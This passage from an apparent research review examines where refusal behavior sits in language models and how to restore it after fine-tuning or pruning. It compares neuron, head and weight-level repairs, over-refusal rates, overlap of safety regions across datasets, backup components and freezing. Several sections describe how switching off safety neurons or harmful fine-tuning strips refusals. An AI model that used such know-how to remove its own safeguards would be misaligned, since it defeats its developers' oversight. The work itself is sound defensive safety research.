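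The table also shows that MMLU is a poor indicator of over-refusal. The 20 percent and 5 percent edits differ by only two points on MMLU but by 82 percentage points in the share of ordinary instructions the model refused.

NeuronTune learns how much to amplify or dampen the activations of selected neurons throughout the model. With 2,000 neurons selected for safety and 500 for ordinary abilities, it refused 83.7 percent of the harmful requests and 7 percent of the Alpaca instructions. DINM needed 10 percent of a layer to refuse about as many harmful requests, and it then also refused 42 percent of the Alpaca instructions.

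Because the two methods reached nearly the same level of safety, this comparison is more useful than most, and it favors the neuron-level method. But the methods differ in much more than granularity. NeuronTune adjusts activations instead of weights, works across all layers, and tunes its adjustments on both harmful and harmless questions. Any of these differences could have reduced the false refusals. NeuronTune also made the model's answers to ordinary instructions much less varied (their entropy fell from 6.1 to 4.3 bits), a drawback that refusal rates don't measure.

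An ablation gives some support for choosing neurons carefully. At a smaller setting, the model refused 49.7 percent of the harmful requests with the full method, but only 8.5 percent without the step that identifies the neurons, slightly fewer than the original model refused. The paper describes this version only as lacking that step, so it isn't clear which neurons the method adjusted instead.

### Restoring whole heads or a few of their weights

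Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, restored safety lost through pruning rather than fine-tuning. Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting weights that contribute little to ordinary tasks. It can also weaken safety, because some of those weights may matter for refusals.

The researchers deleted half of the weights in several models that answer questions about images. To find where to repair them, they silenced one attention head at a time and measured how much the model's response to harmful requests changed. In the few heads with the largest effect, they restored the deleted weights that scored highly for safety and reasonably well for ordinary tasks. For comparison, they tried a coarser repair that restored entire heads.

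Each cell gives ASR, then accuracy on MMBench, a set of questions about images. Cells for the repaired versions also give how many weights the researchers restored per million pruned.

| Version | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-NeXT (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4% / 87.0% | 8.6% / 79.4% |
| Pruned | 11.2% / 85.2% | 10.2% / 75.0% |
| Selected weights restored | 9.0% / 85.0% (2 per million) | 9.2% / 74.6% (80 per million) |
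| Whole heads restored | 9.4% / 84.9% (1,300 per million) | 9.4% / 74.7% (1,423 per million) |

Li, Yi and colleagues conclude that restoring whole heads leaves a model less safe than a much smaller edit does, perhaps because some of the weights in those heads reduce safety. But the safety test had only 500 prompts, and the two repairs differed by just two answers in Qwen and one in LLaVA. The results better support the conclusion that a tiny edit can restore about as much safety as one 650 times larger.

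Restoring fewer weights is valuable for a pruned model because every restored weight undoes some of the compression. The finer repair didn't noticeably help utility. It scored 0.1 points higher on MMBench than restoring whole heads in one model and 0.2 points lower in the other.

The experiment had no control with random heads or random weights, so it tested granularity and size but not location. Even the better repair recovered less than a quarter of the safety Qwen had lost. Pruned weights are also unusually easy to restore, because their original values still fit the weights around them. Fine-tuning can change a weight and its neighbors together, so the original value may no longer work as well.

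### A repair with no safety target

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) restored refusals after fine-tuning without trying to locate them in the weights. Their method, DG-Hard, is meant to recover any ability that fine-tuning has damaged. It requires the original and fine-tuned weights but no examples of harmful requests.

For each weight matrix, the method applies SVD to the change made by fine-tuning and keeps only the strongest pieces. For a square matrix, the cutoff is about 2.86 times the median singular value. If the singular values are 9, 4, 1.2, 1 and 0.8, the median is 1.2 and the cutoff is about 3.4, so the method keeps only the first two pieces. The idea is that a few strong pieces encode the new task, while the many weak ones resemble random noise left by training. In one matrix of Llama 3.2 3B, the method kept 30 of 3,072 pieces.

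Abro and Tahir tested safety in two models, each fine-tuned separately on three harmless tasks. Fine-tuning made four of the six resulting models refuse fewer harmful requests, and the repair recovered between 59 and 100 percent of the loss. For example, Qwen3.5 4B refused 96.0 percent of harmful requests originally, 81.0 percent after training on a pronoun task, and 94.5 percent after the repair.

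The repair also reduced over-refusal. Training Qwen to rank answers to factual questions raised the share of safe XSTest prompts it refused from 2.8 to 15.6 percent, and the repair lowered it to 4.0 percent. Medical training raised Qwen's refusals of harmful requests from 95.0 to 99.5 percent, but the repair lowered them to 91.5 percent, below the original level.

In a larger set of 14 fine-tuned models, DG-Hard kept an average of 97 percent of performance on the fine-tuned task. So a repair can recover refusals and preserve the task without finding a safety region. DG-Hard may work simply by moving the model most of the way back to its original weights. Blending the original and fine-tuned weights does this more directly and preserved the task equally well, but it kept 56 percent of fine-tuning's gains on other benchmarks, compared with 73 percent for DG-Hard. The safety tests didn't include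 blending, so the benefit of removing particular directions is still uncertain.

### What research on editing facts adds

Researchers who edit facts in language models also have to choose where to edit. One standard tool, causal tracing, corrupts the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and then copies the clean internal state back into one part of the model. If the right answer returns, that part seems important for the fact. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the tracing results didn't predict which layers were best to edit.

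Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, confirmed these doubts about causal tracing. They found that edits guided by causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than updating the whole model. They still defended localization, arguing that these methods measure only effects on the final answer and so tend to find the parts that express a fact, when the better target is the part that looks it up. If an edit changes only how the model expresses a fact, the model still stores the fact, and a differently worded question may bring it out.

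In one experiment, researchers changed which sport a model associated with certain athletes. They trained simple classifiers to predict each athlete's sport from the model's internal states, then edited the MLP layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest, on the assumption that the model looks up the sport there. For comparison, they applied the same training to the same number of parameters in locations chosen by causal tracing or at random. They also tried training all the MLP layers, and training the whole model. Edits to the lookup layers held up better when the question was multiple-choice, and had fewer side effects.

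This is close to the fair test that restoration lacks, and it shows that the right kind of localization can help. For a safety repair, though, the better target may be a step after the layers that recognize harm, because removing a fact means destroying stored information, while restoring refusals means getting the model to act on information it probably still has.

The neurons in *ACTR* fit this idea. The researchers selected them for their role in using the reasoning to write the answer, not for detecting harm, which might be why training them caused so few false refusals. The effect of switching neurons off also didn't predict how far training them would lower ASR, which parallels the finding by Hase and colleagues.

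### Which differences are larger than the noise

Small differences between repairs can come from chance. If a model gives unsafe answers to a share p of n test prompts, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 prompts and an attack success rate of 9 percent, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. Testing both repairs on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, but a difference of one or two answers, as in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, is still too small to show which repair is better.

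Repeating a test on the same model can change its score. Abro and Tahir measured a drift of about one point in either direction, so in their capability tests they treated changes of less than three points as no change. Small differences in their safety results probably call for similar caution. They report the original Qwen3.5 three times on the same benchmark, with refusal rates of 95, 96 and 97 percent, although its weights hadn't changed and it always chose the most probable next token.

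By that standard, the differences in ASR between chosen and random neurons in *ACTR* are too small to interpret, as all are below one point. The difference in false refusals is far too large to dismiss. Qwen3 refused 130 of 250 safe prompts after random neurons were trained and 16 after the chosen ones were trained. In *SafeNexus*, the chosen neurons beat the random ones by 13 to 18 points of ASR, which is also well beyond this kind of noise. In the one-shot study, Antidote's seven-point loss on database queries is probably real, but the 0.4-point gap between STAR-DSS and the one-shot repair may not be.

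Training adds noise that these calculations leave out. A different random seed or a different draw of neurons could produce a noticeably different model, and the comparisons in *ACTR* and *SafeNexus* give only one result for each setting. This noise is unlikely to explain the increase in false refusals in *ACTR*, because they rose about tenfold in both models. It could more easily explain a gap of two or three points, which is the difference in task accuracy between many repairs.

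### Does a narrower repair keep more utility?

Task scores provide weak evidence for narrower repairs. The comparison between Antidote and the one-shot repair shows only that a narrow edit can be more harmful than a broader one.

NLSR tests more directly whether location matters after fine-tuning. Randomly selected weights restored much less safety than carefully selected ones but did no more harm to accuracy on an easy sentiment task. If choosing the right weights mainly protected utility, random weights should have lowered accuracy more.

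The evidence that location matters is stronger for over-refusal, which is just as important to users. The effect in *ACTR* is large and appears in two models, but it comes from strengthening intact models with an unusual reward. *SafeEvo* found that selected neurons had no such advantage over random ones after ordinary training on refusals. Whether choosing the right location prevents false refusals may depend on how strongly the training pushes the model to refuse.

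A developer who mainly wants to preserve task performance therefore has little reason to start with localization. Training on one or a few refusals takes less work, and the result is easy to check with XSTest and the developer's own task. If the repaired model refuses too many harmless requests, it makes sense to try a gentler edit or add harmless examples to the training data before searching for safety neurons.

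## Whether the same location is found each time

If a method locates the part of a model responsible for refusing, it should find roughly the same part whichever harmful requests a researcher uses for the search. Across ten datasets, existing methods choose weights or neurons that overlap far more than they would by chance, but much less than they would if safety occupied a fixed region. This limited overlap weakens claims about where a model stores safety. It matters less for repairing the model, because several different sets of weights may restore refusals equally well.

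### Three criteria and a measure of overlap

Li, Su and colleagues propose three criteria for a safety region. Reliability requires that changing the region changes how the model responds to harmful requests. Locality requires that the change does not affect the model's other abilities. Convergent identifiability requires that different safety datasets lead to the same region, even when each covers a different kind of harm.

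A method can meet the first two criteria without finding the same location each time. Zhao and colleagues switched off the safety neurons they had found in Llama 2, about half a percent of the total, and the average attack success rate rose from 4.2 to 87.2 percent. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 6.0 percent. Without the safety neurons, average accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K fell from 36.5 to 34.8 percent, so the model could still do most other work. But Zhao and colleagues found these neurons using a single collection of harmful requests, and they might have found different ones using another.

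Li, Su and colleagues measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of items found in all the sets divided by the number found in at least one. Suppose one dataset yields neurons 1 to 4, a second yields 2 to 5, and a third yields 3 to 6. The first two sets share three neurons out of five, so their IoU is 0.6. All three sets share only two neurons out of six, so the IoU drops to 0.33. Adding a set can't enlarge the shared group or shrink the total, so it never raises the IoU.

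The IoU of ten sets can be lower than the overlap between any two of them. Suppose each of ten sets has 100 neurons, 80 of them common to all ten and 20 found in no other set. Any two sets share 80 percent of their neurons, but the IoU of all ten is 80 / (80 + 200), or 0.29.

Random sets would score far lower. If each of n random sets contains a share q of all the items, the expected IoU is roughly

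qⁿ / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

With ten sets that each contain 20 percent of the items, this is about 0.0000001. With 1 percent each, it is effectively zero.

### What ten datasets gave

Li, Su and colleagues tested four kinds of localization, from single weights to whole layers. For each, they used the original study's dataset and nine more of the same size, drawn from public collections of harmful requests. They report no IoU for layers because they couldn't reproduce the exact boundaries of the safety layers.

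The table shows the IoU of all ten sets, before and after subtracting the parts that score highly on ordinary instructions. The ranges show how the IoU varies with the cutoff for how many weights to select.

| Method and unit | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, single weights | 0.29–0.42 → 0.17–0.24 | n/a | 0.30–0.42 → 0.20–0.26 | 0.35–0.46 → 0.21–0.26 |
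| Wanda, single weights | 0.57–0.72 → 0.27–0.35 | n/a | 0.56–0.69 → 0.28–0.37 | 0.57–0.69 → 0.26–0.37 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method, neurons | 0.62 → 0.16 | 0.58 → 0.19 | 0.57 → 0.17 | 0.48 → 0.14 |
| NLSR, LoRA entries | n/a | 0.39 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.001 | 0.45 → 0.09 |

Results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 were close to those for the 7-billion-parameter version. Even the lowest value before subtraction, 0.01 for NLSR on Mistral, is tens of thousands of times higher than random sets of that size would give.

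Sets can easily overlap more than chance predicts, though, because part of a Wanda score is the size of the weight, which doesn't depend on the dataset. Ten collections of recipes would probably also produce sets with a high IoU. Comparing the safety results with results from ten unrelated datasets would show how much of the agreement is related to harm, but the study has no such baseline.

How a method scores the parts of a model seems to affect agreement more than how finely it divides the model. SNIP and Wanda both select single weights, yet Wanda's sets agree much better than SNIP's. Before subtraction, Wanda's sets agree about as well as the sets of whole neurons.

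NLSR's figures may understate the agreement. NLSR selects entries of the LoRA matrices B and A, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. For example, swapping two columns of B and the matching rows of A leaves BA unchanged but moves the entries to new positions. Two separately trained updates could therefore make the same change to a model while sharing few selected positions.

#### Removing the parts that ordinary tasks need

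Subtraction removes a larger share of the common neurons than the drop in IoU suggests. Suppose the ten sets for Llama 2 neurons contain 100 different neurons, 62 of them common to all ten. To bring the IoU down to 0.16, subtraction has to remove at least 55 of those 62, leaving about 7 shared neurons out of 45. So nearly nine-tenths of the neurons found with every dataset also scored among the highest for ordinary instructions.

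The neurons found consistently across datasets are mostly ones the model uses for everything. This fits the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that safety has no linear subspace to itself. It also makes it hard to choose which neurons to edit, since editing the consistent ones carries more risk for ordinary tasks, while the set of safety-only neurons depends heavily on the dataset.

#### The order of the datasets

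Adding datasets one by one can make a region look stable when it isn't. Li, Su and colleagues applied Zhao and colleagues' method to Llama 3, starting with the original dataset and then adding the nine new ones. The last addition lowered the IoU after subtraction by only 3.3 percent, which looks like convergence. When they reversed the order, adding the original dataset last lowered it by 23.7 percent.

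Both orders end at 0.19 because they end with the same ten sets. They differ before that because the nine new datasets came from one source and were almost identical in overall meaning, so adding each one changed little. The nine sets alone had an IoU of about 0.25, so even closely matched datasets didn't produce closely matched regions.

#### One kind of harm at a time

Li, Su and colleagues also built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs, violence or cybercrime. For each pair of datasets, they measured how similar the two were in meaning and how much the regions found with them overlapped.

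For SNIP and Wanda, more similar datasets gave more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77 after subtraction. These correlations come from only five datasets, or ten pairs, and the weakest could easily be due to chance. For the neuron method, tested on twelve kinds of harm, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. The subject of the requests therefore explains some of the instability of single weights but little of the instability of neurons.

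Language seems to make a bigger difference. When Zhao and colleagues searched for safety neurons in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, the sets for two languages typically shared less than 30 percent of their neurons. If the two sets are the same size, that is an IoU below 0.18.

### Maps that disagree

Studies that use different methods disagree even about which region of the model to search. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a map based on ten models that read both text and images. The table compares this map with four others.

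| Study | Parts searched | Where safety appears to be |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Attention and MLP neurons | Early layers; in Llama 2, 77 percent in attention |
| *Safety Layers* | Whole layers | A block of middle layers |
| Pan and colleagues | MLP neurons | Every layer of Llama 3.1, with a peak near layer 13 and another concentration later |
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neurons | Mostly deep layers in Llama 2 and Mistral; first and last layers in Gemma |
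| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Attention and MLP neurons | Middle layers, mainly the MLP's gates |

A gate is the part of an MLP that controls how strongly each of its neurons responds.

Some of these disagreements arise because the researchers searched different parts of the model. Pan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues searched only MLP neurons, so neither could have found safety neurons in the attention blocks. Other disagreements arise because the researchers measured different things. Chen and colleagues looked for neurons whose activations safety training had changed, but a late-layer neuron's activations may change only because its input from earlier layers has changed. Pan and colleagues looked for neurons that help the model answer safely when the request comes with a jailbreak.

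The evidence for early layers comes from Zhao and colleagues, who switched off safety neurons one layer at a time. When they started from the front, refusals had almost disappeared after the first 10 layers in Llama 2 and Mistral, and after the first 16 in Llama 3. When they started from the back, they had to switch off nearly all the safety neurons to get the same effect. Refusal in these models evidently depends on something the early neurons do. A repair in later layers could still work, as SPECTRA's does, by strengthening a signal that is too weak when it reaches them.

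The disagreement about attention is harder to explain. Two studies, one by Zhao and colleagues and one by Li, Zhang and colleagues, searched both attention and MLP neurons. One located safety mostly in attention and the other mostly in MLP gates. The two groups used different models and different tests, and neither tried the other's method on its own models, so it isn't yet possible to tell whether the results differ because of the models or the methods.

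### Stable training, unstable datasets

Chen and colleagues got a much more encouraging result when they repeated the whole training process five times with different random seeds and looked for safety neurons each time. The sets overlapped by more than 95 percent, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 6 percent of their neurons in Llama 2.

This is compatible with the low IoU values because the two studies varied different things. Chen and colleagues varied the randomness of training, while Li, Su and colleagues varied the requests they used to search a finished model. Chen and colleagues' training was also unusually constrained. Every run began from the same pretrained model and could only rescale signals in the MLP layers, which leaves less room for safety to end up in different neurons. Full fine-tuning might give less consistent results.

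A developer repairing a model already has the model but must choose a dataset of requests for the search, so stability across datasets is the more relevant kind for repair.

Chen and colleagues tried several prompt datasets, but they compared the effects of the neurons each one found, not whether the neurons were the same. Neurons found with similar kinds of prompts had similar effects on safety when patched, and neurons found with safety prompts worked best. Two sets of neurons could therefore differ considerably and still have similar effects.

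### Why the sets differ

A model may have no sizable region that serves safety alone. The evidence, especially the finding that subtraction removes most of what the datasets have in common, fits this view better than the stronger claim that there is no safety region at all. That claim is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which switching off chosen neurons had a very large effect and switching off random ones had almost none.

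With SNIP on Llama 2, the top 1 percent of weights overlapped less across datasets (IoU 0.29) than the top 9 percent did (IoU 0.42). Wanda showed the same pattern. If the safety region had a sharp core and vague edges, the top 1 percent should overlap more, because different datasets would yield the same core and differ only in borderline weights. The scores probably decline gradually, so any cutoff between safety weights and other weights is partly arbitrary.

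The scores could also reflect the particular dataset. Li, Zhang and colleagues searched for neurons that make a model refuse when the harmful content is in a picture and the accompanying text is neutral. In Qwen2.5-VL they found a single neuron. Switching it off lowered refusals by 40 points on held-out pictures from the same collection, but had no effect on pictures from other sources. Switching off the visual neurons found in any of the models lowered refusals by at most 6.3 points on pictures from other sources. The neurons for harmful text generalized better. In Qwen2.5-VL, switching them off lowered refusals by 21.0 points on requests from the original datasets and by 16.5 points on a separate one.

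Different datasets may also find different neurons because the model handles some kinds of harm separately. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that switching off 50 general safety neurons changed a model's responses to 7 of 17 suicide-related prompts from unclear answers to refusals, apparently because the neurons specific to that subject were still active. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a mismatch between datasets is not always an error in the method.

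The same study found that these 50 neurons control a stock refusal template more than any knowledge of harm. With 50 to 200 neurons switched off, the model stopped using the template but still warned about the harm. Li, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that several of their models mainly lost the usual refusal phrases. Searching with a dataset of requests that draw stock refusals may therefore find neurons that control the wording, while using requests that draw longer explanations may find different neurons.

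Finally, different sets of neurons may be able to perform the same function, as the refusal circuits in *SafeEvo* did despite their low overlap. Two methods for strengthening models encourage this redundancy. One of them, *NeuronGuard* (2026), repeatedly finds the current safety neurons, switches them off during training and teaches the model to refuse without them, so other neurons can evidently take over refusal.

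*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in a model trained with its own method. In the original Llama 3 8B, removing safety neurons raised ASR to 88 percent and lowered accuracy on harmless tasks by 13 percent. In the trained version, ASR reached only 78 percent, even after accuracy had fallen by nearly 25 percent. Safety was spread over more neurons, so it was harder to remove without damaging other abilities.

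### Components that take over

Scoring parts one at a time can miss redundant ones, including backups that do little until another part fails. The main example in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is GPT-2, a small language model, completing the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads contribute most to predicting "Mary". Removing all three only reduces the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads increase their contribution.

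Such backups are hard to find by testing the intact model. The toy example below has a main component and three others, and shows how much removing each of those three changes the answer.

| Component | Main component present | Main component removed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary contributor | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Irrelevant part | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, the backup and the irrelevant part look identical. Gong and colleagues prove that this can happen with any score based only on a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it from the intact model. SNIP, Wanda and the importance score from Zhao and colleagues are all of this kind.

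Their own method, conditional co-ablation, ranks components by the last column:

growth = effect of removal after the main set is gone − effect of removal while it is present

The ranking's score is the probability that it places a known backup above another randomly chosen head, so guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 0.941, and the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other groups of three heads instead, with similar damage, lowered the score to about 0.40, so the method was finding backups specifically for the original three.

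The method is limited for safety work because the researcher must already know the main set, and nobody has tested it on refusals. The evidence is also weaker outside this well-studied circuit. In 12 further tests, a component's growth was usually related to how much repair it carried, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

#### Backups in refusal

Li, Zhang and colleagues looked for backup neurons involved in refusal. They found a first group of safety neurons, held those at their average activation on harmless requests, and searched again, then repeated the process for a third round. The three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL. Across the ten models, the first round found between 38 and 78 percent of the neurons eventually found, so a method that stops after one round could miss more than half of them.

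Some of the later neurons may not be backups, because each round tests a limited number of candidates and the second may test neurons that the first did not. Running the second round without holding the first group fixed would show how many neurons are found only after the first group stops working.

#### Released instead of switched on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most apparent backups were active all along. In their account, a component may normally push against the main signal in proportion to the signal's strength. Removing the signal also removes that push, which looks like a backup switching on.

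They describe a component's contribution as

contribution = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the main signal, equal to 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone. A component with γ below zero is a counterweight. If own is 1 and γ is −3, it contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 after the removal.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models that judged whether statements were true. Of the 81 components that the main signal could reach, 68 had a reliably nonzero γ, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

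Whether a component is a dormant backup or a counterweight affects which scoring methods can find it. A fully dormant backup has no effect in the intact model, so removing it alone cannot reveal it. Removing a counterweight strengthens the behavior. Li, Zhang and colleagues accept only neurons whose removal weakens refusal, so their first round would reject a counterweight that a later round might accept. A score that ignores direction could find it in the first round. Researchers could test the two accounts of refusal neurons by removing each neuron found in later rounds from the intact model, one at a time, and measuring the change in refusal.

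### How much an unstable location matters for a repair

A repair only needs a location that works, even if others would work too, so a low IoU can't show that a chosen set fails to restore refusals. NLSR's sets had an IoU of 0.01 for Mistral and 0.39 for Llama 3, yet the repair reduced unsafe replies by nearly two-thirds in both models. This is weak evidence that overlap doesn't matter, because much of NLSR's success comes from amplified weights, but nothing in these results suggests that low overlap prevents a repair.

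This problem affects protection more than restoration. A method that restores refusals only has to change enough of the right weights, while one that preserves them by freezing weights has to freeze nearly every weight that fine-tuning could damage, including the backups. If a second dataset would have added many more weights to the list, the first list was probably too short. This may be one reason studies disagree about whether freezing a safety region works.

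Instability also makes a repair less predictable. Repairing neurons found with English requests about cybercrime may restore refusals of similar requests but do much less for other subjects or languages. A test set drawn from the same source as the search data would hide this, as it did with the visual neurons. Reusing a published list of safety neurons is risky for the same reason.

Finding a different location each time would most weaken the claim that localization explains where a model's safety resides. If ten datasets lead to ten noticeably different sets of weights and each set allows a good repair, none of them can be the single safety region. Localization would then be only a convenient way to choose which weights to edit.

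### Linking overlap to repair

Li, Su and colleagues leave the relationship between overlap and actual safety to future work. Researchers could study it by damaging one chat model with ordinary fine-tuning and using ten datasets to find ten sets of neurons. They would then repair ten copies of the damaged model with the same method, using a different set of neurons for each, and test every copy on the same harmful requests, harmless requests and tasks.

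Three more kinds of copy would serve as controls. One would edit only neurons common to all ten sets, another only neurons found in a single set, and the third random neurons. All the edits should contain the same number of neurons in each layer. The explanations for low overlap predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| No region | Random neurons work about as well as chosen ones |
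| Vague edges | The common neurons work best, and those from a single set do little better than random |
| Scores track the dataset | Each repair works best on the kind of harm used to find its neurons |
| Different sets do the same job | All ten repairs work about equally well, even where the sets barely overlap |

Ten sets form 45 pairs, so with several training runs per set, the researchers could also check whether copies with more similar sets refuse more of the same requests.

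A developer can run a much smaller version of this test by finding the neurons twice, using requests from different sources, and repairing a separate copy of the model with each list. If both copies refuse the same harmful requests and answer the same harmless ones, the difference between the lists matters little. If the copies disagree on a request, at least one of the repairs doesn't handle it properly.

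## Whether a repair survives further fine-tuning

There is little evidence that a repaired model keeps its refusals through another round of fine-tuning, and none yet that a narrower repair lasts longer. The results discussed so far for repairs of subspaces, layers, neurons and circuits come from tests right after the edit. In the main experiment that attacked a model again after repair, the repair covered the whole model. Most of the remaining evidence comes from studies of how long refusals last when researchers protect or strengthen a still-undamaged model.

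### Five rounds of damage and repair

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang and colleagues damaged and repaired Llama 3.1 five times in a row. In each round, they trained the model on deliberately harmful examples, then repaired it by training on the safe-rlhf dataset. After each step, they merged the changes into the weights and tested the model.

Every repair still worked, but the share of unsafe answers after repair rose gradually over the rounds. The share after damage gradually fell, so the model also became harder to damage. Utility fell modestly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that both shares would eventually level off, as they seemed to with two other repair datasets.

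These trends fit the idea that each round leaves traces of earlier ones. If M is the weight change from a round of damage and R the change from the repair that follows, the weights after five rounds are

W₅ = W₀ + (M₁ + R₁) + (M₂ + R₂) + … + (M₅ + R₅)

The repair restores the behavior without subtracting M. Suppose the first of two coordinates controls refusal and the second affects ordinary tasks. If damage moves the model by (−2, 1) and repair moves it by (2, 0.5), the first coordinate returns to its starting value but the second is off by 1.5. After five such rounds of damage and repair, the second is off by 7.5.

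The experiment covered one model and one repair method, ORPO, although DPO had restored more safety in the single-round tests. It also measured only unsafe answers and benchmark scores, so it could have missed a rise in over-refusal. The damage was deliberate, so a developer who adds harmless data every month might see a slower decline, or none.

Testing whether granularity matters would take a different experiment. Researchers could repair copies of one damaged model at several granularities until all had the same attack success rate, fine-tune every copy on the same harmless data, and compare how quickly the refusals disappear. The result is hard to predict because later training might easily override a change to a few weights, or it might leave most of those weights alone.

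### Repairing again after every update

If repairs don't last, a developer can make them easy enough to repeat. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) builds a restoration module once for each model family and reuses it on every fine-tuned version.

They start by slightly weakening a copy of the safe model. They then train LoRA matrices that make the weakened copy behave like the safe one again, and keep those matrices in the 70 percent of layers that respond most strongly to harmful text compared with harmless text. To repair a fine-tuned model, they add the stored change to each of these layers:

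W′ = W + αΔW_safe

Only α, one number per layer, needs training for each new model. This takes 64 harmful requests and 64 examples from the developer's own task.

Across five models and four harmless tasks, fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 32.2 to 39.9 percent, and the SafeGene module then lowered it to 28.4 percent. Task accuracy stayed at about 90 percent. The final rate is below the original, so the module strengthens safety as well as restoring it. The improvement ranged from 4.4 points in Llama 3 8B to 21.5 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model. On the same fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B models, SafeGene's attack success rate averaged 33.8 percent across two benchmarks, compared with 37.8 for SafeMERGE and 40.6 for Safe LoRA, two methods that sound more narrowly targeted.

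The absolute rate of harmful replies depends heavily on the judge. For the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, the main judge labeled about 43 percent of replies harmful, while a second judge labeled 80 of a sample of 2,400 harmful, or about 3 percent. The module reduced harmful replies under both judges, and the second labeled only 11 replies harmful after the repair.

Tuning α contributed little. With every α left at 1, the attack success rate on one benchmark was only 1.0 to 1.6 points higher than with tuned values, so the stored module achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement without any adjustment. This is encouraging for models that are updated often.

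But Wang and colleagues tested four separately fine-tuned versions of each model, not one model updated four times. They also didn't fine-tune a repaired model again, so their results show that a repair can be reused, but not whether it lasts. In principle, a developer could detach the module before each update and reattach it afterward, which would keep repairs from accumulating in the weights. The changes from fine-tuning would still accumulate, and the stored module might eventually no longer fit the model. Wang and colleagues also leave it to users of the method to check for over-refusal.

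### Freezing the safety region

A developer who controls the next round of fine-tuning can also freeze the weights that matter for refusing. Freezing is meant to protect existing safety, but it could also preserve a repair. Studies disagree about whether it works.

The evidence against it comes from Wei and colleagues. They ranked Llama 2's weights by importance for refusals, froze the highest-ranked share and fine-tuned the rest on harmless Alpaca examples. The table shows the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests.

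| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

After 10 examples, freezing two-thirds of the model cut the attack success rate by more than half. After 100 examples, the difference was only five points, which is within the noise for a test of this size. Freezing seems to have delayed the loss of safety without preventing it.

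By contrast, *Safety Layers* and the *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* report that freezing the regions they identify preserves safety. Zhao and colleagues designed RSN-Tune for a similar purpose; it trains only neurons that ordinary text doesn't rely on.

The number of frozen weights probably doesn't explain the disagreement. One layer holds 3 percent of Llama 2's weights, so even a frozen block of ten layers would contain less than half as many weights as Wei and colleagues froze in their largest test. The arrangement of the frozen weights may matter more. Wei and colleagues froze weights scattered through every matrix and left other weights in the same matrices trainable. A frozen block of whole layers keeps computing the same function of its inputs, although earlier layers can still change those inputs and later layers can process the outputs differently.

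The strength of the test is another likely reason. Wei and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 94 percent after training on 100 harmless examples, but the same model appeared to lose far less safety when Qi and colleagues trained it on all of Alpaca. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. If their training was also harsher, a method that looks useless in their table might work well under gentler training. The protection that Guo and colleagues got from LoRA also faded with more training.

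Both sides need random controls to complete their case. Wei and colleagues didn't freeze an equal number of randomly chosen weights, so even the benefit after 10 examples may come from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones were frozen. A useful comparison would freeze equal amounts of chosen layers, random layers, chosen scattered weights and random scattered weights, each in a separate copy of the model, then test each copy as fine-tuning continues.

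### The rerouting hypothesis

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning builds new pathways around the frozen weights. Refusal depends on more than the frozen neurons. Suppose a frozen neuron outputs 1 for a harmful request, and a later layer multiplies that output by 2 to get the refusal score. Fine-tuning can reduce the multiplier to 0 without changing the neuron. It can also change earlier weights so that the neuron no longer responds to the request, or add a stronger signal toward compliance elsewhere.

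Freezing 67 percent of Llama 2's weights leaves about 2.2 billion trainable. That is plenty for such changes, because LoRA often weakens refusals by training far fewer.

Zhang and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers of Gemma 2 as it processed a harmful question. In the original model, words such as "sorry" appeared in the later layers. One damaged version produced hesitant words there instead, while another produced words about the harmful act from layer 30 onward. The second pattern looks more like a new computational route than a weakened refusal. But this evidence comes from a single question and from models with no frozen weights.

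One could test for rerouting directly by fine-tuning a model with its safety neurons frozen, then checking whether they still respond to harmful requests. If they respond as before and the model complies anyway, later layers must be failing to use their output or overriding it. If they no longer respond, the change is in earlier layers. Wei and colleagues didn't run this test, so rerouting remains a plausible explanation for the results in their table.

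Resetting a few safety neurons leaves them no better protected than they were before, so the next round of fine-tuning could bypass them in the same way. Freezing the repaired neurons would preserve their weights but not necessarily the model's refusals.

### When an update starts out harmless

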